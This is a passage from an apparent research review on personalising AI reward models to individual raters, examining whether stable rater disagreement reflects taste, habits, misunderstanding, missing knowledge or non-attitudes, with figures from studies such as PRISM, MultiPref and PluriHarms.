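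Unlike tests on held-out pairs, *PRISM-X* had participants judge responses written for them, and did so two years after PRISM, so a passing mood in 2023 can't explain the results. When shown the instructions they had written for PRISM, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Changed tastes are therefore unlikely to explain the small gain, although people may be inclined to endorse their own earlier words.

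The two models were trained with different procedures, so their 1.46-point difference may have reasons unrelated to the participant. The experiment did not include a condition in which some people receive responses based on another participant's embedding, or on the generic one the model uses for strangers. That would change only the person term while keeping the same trained model.

The researchers also estimated how consistent participants were by turning each person's ratings of the four models into a ranking and comparing it with the ranking they gave in the same trial. The top model matched in 68.8% of cases. The mismatches suggest that even an excellent person term would often fail to predict a participant's favourite, although some may reflect differences between rating and ranking.

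GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographic details and written statements. The simulated participants held their own conversations and ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants, with a correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human estimates of the models' popularity. But they named the real participant's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Judging from the human rankings, always naming the personalised model would have been right about a third of the time. Simulations given the participants' actual conversations named the favourite 40.1% of the time, but they reversed the order of the personalised and pooled models, which were close in the human rankings. Simulated people can therefore be useful for comparing models on average while being poor substitutes for the individuals whose tastes a person term should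 capture.

### Constructed personas and real raters

Success with constructed personas shows that a method can recover differences between raters when they exist in a suitable form, but real raters may not differ in that form. A persona usually follows its assigned taste in every choice, and researchers often remove pairs on which it would be nearly indifferent. Both conditions make the differences easier to recover, and both applied to the simulated raters for RBD.

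This can greatly affect how much data is usable. Suppose half the personas always want formal answers and the other half always want casual ones. If every comparison involves that contrast, a model can predict all of a persona's other choices from a single one, while a pooled model would score 50%.

Suppose real raters also split evenly, but follow their taste only 60% of the time, and only a tenth of comparisons involve formality. A rater with 15 comparisons then makes only one or two choices about formality. A single such choice matches the rater's taste 60% of the time, and a model that relies on it correctly predicts 52% of the rater's later choices about formality. Over all comparisons, it beats the pooled model by 0.2 points. Perfect knowledge of every rater's taste would raise accuracy by only one point, even though every rater has a lasting taste.

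A planted signal would be more informative if it resembled this second population. Researchers could add tastes of varying strength to real comparisons, let them affect only some prompts, keep the raters' own inconsistency, and find the weakest taste the method recovers. If the method reliably found tastes too weak to matter to users but found none in the original choices, that would be much stronger evidence that those choices contained no useful taste of the kind the method can represent.

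## Lasting differences that are not taste

A person term can predict a rater's choices accurately for years without capturing what the rater likes. Suppose a rater who earns a fixed sum per comparison always picks the longer answer, because comparing lengths takes less effort than reading both. A model fitted to these choices gives the rater a large positive weight on length. Removing that weight or replacing it with another rater's makes the predictions worse, and the weight also improves predictions on conversations not used in training. The rater makes the same choices when shown the same comparisons again, so every statistical check suggests that this person loves long answers.

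### Habits, misreadings and missing knowledge

Some people answering questionnaires favour the ends of a rating scale, some favour the midpoint, and some agree with almost any statement. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* cites research that found these response styles to be stable over time and consistent across tests of different traits. These lasting differences between people have nothing to do with the content of the questions.

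Careful design can keep some habits out of the person term. If a rater always picks the first response shown, randomizing the order makes the habit look like error, because it no longer correlates with any feature of the text. Length can't be randomized this way because it is part of the response. But a developer could add pairs in which the longer answer is longer only because it repeats itself. A rater who likes detail should then pick the shorter answer, while one who uses length as a shortcut to save effort will still pick the longer one.

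Raters can also misread the task consistently. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The three might want the same chatbot and differ only in how they interpret the question. A model with a person term would treat the first as wanting facts and the second as wanting comfort, when the right remedy is to reword the question.

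Missing knowledge also produces lasting differences. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) imagine two people who are each asked twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The person with medical expertise correctly says yes both times, and the other says no both times.

Suppose response A states the claim and response B denies it. Half of the raters know the claim is true and pick A 90% of the time, while the other half believe it is false and pick B 90% of the time. These proportions match the earlier example of two groups with opposite leanings, so τ, the persistent disagreement between raters, is again 0.64.

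A population that split just as consistently between preferring long and short answers would produce identical figures. If few raters would rather decline to choose, the decision rule of Saravanan and colleagues leads to personalising in both cases. That makes sense for length, but for vitamin D it would mean telling half of the users something false about their health.

A rater's ignorance of one fact has little influence on most person terms, because each term has to fit the rater's choices on many prompts. But ignorance of a whole subject can affect many of those choices. A rater who can't check medical claims may go by how confident a response sounds, and the model would treat this as a taste for confidence. A chatbot personalised to that taste would sound more confident to users who are less able to notice its mistakes.

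### When one person wants different things

A reward model can also misclassify taste as error, because what a person wants can vary with context. Suppose a user wants short answers at work and long ones at home, chooses accordingly 90% of the time, and asks 70% of their questions at work. A model with one fixed weight on length always predicts that this user will choose the short answer. It is right 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time and treats the other 34% of choices as errors, although only 10% are.

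Repeated questions can mislead in the same way. When this user answers a question twice, the answers differ 18% of the time if both come from the same setting and 82% of the time if one comes from work and the other from home. A developer who repeated questions at random moments, without recording the setting, would see the answers differ about 45% of the time and might conclude that the user hardly cares about length.

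A fixed person term can handle some of this, because shared reward functions like those of Eldagla and colleagues depend on the prompt as well as the response. If one function rewards brevity on work topics and another rewards it elsewhere, two fixed weights can represent a person's preferences in both settings. In *MiCRo* (2025), the weights in a mixture of Bradley–Terry models also depend on the prompt. *EXACT* (2026) retrieves what a user preferred on similar topics instead of pooling all of that user's data.

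All three approaches need the prompt to reveal the context, but it often won't show that someone is in a hurry, and it may not show their mood. A person who wants comfort one day and blunt advice the next has no lasting preference between the two, yet may have chosen well on both days.

### Causes of disagreement in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Mean-Var (KL) reward head, also tried to find out why raters disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They read 100 random examples of diverging preferences from each dataset and listed ten causes. The table gives the share of examples with each cause. The last column is an interpretation of what could make the disagreement a lasting difference between people.

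| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Possible lasting difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Habit of reading vague requests one way |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Taste for detail or brevity, or a way to save effort |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Taste for lists, headings or plain paragraphs |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste, perhaps specific to one text |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Knowledge of the subject |
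| Safety | 16% | 0% | Values |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Expectations of what a chatbot should attempt |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Values |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | Values, or taste in tone |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Ability to spot the error |

The shares add up to about 160% because one example can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues group the four causes from verbosity to complexity under response style and the next four under refusals. They attribute most disagreement to individual preferences because factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of cases.

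The list makes it hard to dismiss disagreement as carelessness, but it is weaker evidence for lasting taste. The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters. When three of them coded 50 new examples from each dataset, they agreed moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two responses can also differ in length without length being the reason for the disagreement. Knowing how often raters agreed on pairs that differed just as much would help.

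Even when the cause of a disagreement is correctly identified, it may not reflect a lasting difference between raters. One MultiPref prompt asks for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and the same rater might prefer a different poem on a different day. The same person could also read an underspecified prompt, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server", in either of two reasonable ways. Response style and refusals are the most likely to divide people consistently, but confirming this would require each rater to judge several comparisons of the same kind.

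### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before deciding how to combine people's answers, developers should check whether the answers express preferences at all. They draw on public opinion research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because someone had asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

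A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so a change in wording or context can change the answer. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or in how the rater carried it out. Genuine preferences should stay similar over time and across equivalent wordings, and should fit the person's answers to related questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same PRISM participant gave on very similar prompts. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. This overstates inconsistency, because the two responses were practically identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs, and someone with a preference would score different responses differently. They then classified the 44 conflicting pairs in which the same model had also written both responses.

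| Kind of answer | Share of the 44 conflicts | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 57% | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 32% | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 9% | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen raters |
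| Genuine but unsettled preference | 2% | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | Use for training |

These are shares of the conflicts, so they don't mean that 57% of PRISM's scores are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what people could care about. They classed every conflict over generic content as a non-attitude, but some of these scores may reflect context. A greeting might deserve a lower score beside a warmer one, and "You're welcome" might deserve a lower score after a bad conversation than after a good one.

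Their second dataset, PluriHarms, has harm scores for prompts that ask for much the same thing in different words. On three such pairs, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to a similar request with different technical wording. This is stronger evidence that wording can affect an answer, although a rater without technical knowledge may not have realised that the requests were alike.

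The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that treating all raters alike biases the result. But a rater who gives almost everything a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter based on score differences may favour strict raters and remove lenient opinions along with careless answers.

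They propose that developers repeat questions in a later session, reword them, reverse the order of the responses, and ask several questions about the same value. Low consistency over time suggests non-attitudes, and sensitivity to wording suggests constructed preferences. The researchers acknowledge that these checks can't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative. The rater who always picks the longer answer would probably pass them too.

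### Whether to keep or correct disagreement

People who want to preserve disagreement see it as information about values. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) takes this side, and the causes listed by Zhang and colleagues support it. If someone has always wanted brief answers, averaging their choices with everyone else's loses a preference that a chatbot could easily have respected. But the vitamin D example shows that a chatbot shouldn't cater to every stable difference.

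Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking answers first, then using methods that preserve people's genuine differences. One objection is that a reliability model with enough parameters could treat the inconsistencies as noise. They reply that different kinds of answer need different treatment, because a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some if the wording stays fixed. This is a good reason not to use one noise parameter for every kind of answer. It does not justify relying on consistency alone, which would remove many inconsistent answers but leave stable biases in place.

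A third view is that statistics can locate stable variation but can't identify what it is. Saravanan and colleagues state that τ may reflect enduring values or nuisance factors, such as different scoring standards and hidden interpretations of the task, and that their theorems don't determine which. The two populations with identical figures for length and vitamin D show why this view must be right.

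Chew and colleagues propose having people review one another's labels. If approval depends mainly on the item, the task probably has a single correct answer that is sometimes hard to find. If it depends on who wrote and who reviewed the label, people may be applying different but coherent interpretations. The reviews add useful evidence, but people who share a misconception will also approve one another's labels, so the misinformed raters in the vitamin D example would look like a group with its own interpretation.

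Someone therefore has to interpret a stable difference, which gives that person considerable power. A developer could dismiss an inconvenient minority opinion as a misunderstanding. The interpretation is easier to defend if it rests on evidence that the raters could check or dispute.

### Reasons, second thoughts and known answers

An obvious first step is to ask raters for their reasons. These can show whether a rating reflects a factual belief, such as that vitamin D has nothing to do with bones, or a complaint about style, such as that the answer rambles.

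But people's explanations of their choices can be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants compare chatbot responses. On four trials each, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants failed to detect 91% of the swaps. One person who had rejected an answer calling Lucifer a planet then praised its "specific and accurate information".

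This is good evidence that a reason given afterwards may not explain the choice, but weaker evidence that the participants had no preference when they chose. The page showed only one response, so they couldn't compare the two again, and some of their justifications matched the response they had originally picked. Repeating the original comparison would be a better test of whether their preferences were stable.

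Reasons may be more useful if raters write them while choosing and review them later. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 items by whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a sentence to explain each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without names attached, and said whether each made sense for its label.

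Annotators confirmed 89% of their own explanations. Keeping only the labels confirmed by the annotators who gave them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 (1 is perfect) and reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Some of the original disagreement was therefore error by the annotators' own standards, but much of it remained. Seeing other people's explanations may have helped annotators notice mistakes or pushed them towards the majority.

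Self-review also misses errors that annotators don't recognise. Of the 153 explanations for the neutral label that failed review, 92 failed only because other annotators rejected them. Chew and colleagues analysed these data and found that the chance of someone rejecting their own label depended much more on the annotator than on the item. In their model, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own labels, and an annotator one standard deviation higher rejects about 21%. This estimate is rough because there were only four annotators, and a high rate could mean either careless labelling or strict reviewing.

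*EVADE* (2025) uses language models to generate and validate the explanations. This could save annotators time, but it tests whether someone could defend a label and doesn't show why a particular person chose it.

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), an economics experiment, tested more directly whether people stand by their choices on reflection. Participants first selected rules they wanted their choices to follow, then chose between lotteries. Under one rule, transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. Participants whose choices broke a rule they had selected could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. The experiment also included control rules that stated the opposite of the standard ones, to measure how far people would go along with any rule.

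Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data. When participants resolved a conflict by changing the choice or dropping the rule, they changed the choice 79% of the time for standard rules and 36% for control rules. But with statistical tests that Bayle and colleagues considered more appropriate, the difference was reliable for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives (adding an option shouldn't change your choice between the others). A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the independence rule, with smaller effects.

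A developer could use the same method with raters, for example by showing them three of their own choices that form a cycle. If a rater changes one of the choices, that choice was probably a slip. If not, the rater may have meant all three, or may not have seen the conflict. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people fail to revise violations of the other rules partly because those rules are harder to understand.

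Questions with known answers can test whether a stable difference comes from missing knowledge. Suppose a developer shows the vitamin D raters reliable evidence for the claim and then repeats the comparison. If everyone accepts the evidence and picks A 90% of the time, τ falls from 0.64 to zero. Telling the other population which answer is longer should change nothing, because they already know. To check that raters aren't simply obeying, the developer could give another group an equally firm message about taste, such as that experts prefer short answers, and count how many switch.

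If only 80% of the misinformed raters accept the correction, 10% of the population still picks B 90% of the time, and τ is 0.23, above the 0.15 threshold for personalising. But the remaining disagreement isn't necessarily a matter of taste. The raters who still pick B may distrust the source or may have chosen B for its style. Asking them to compare two true answers, one in each style, would help show which.
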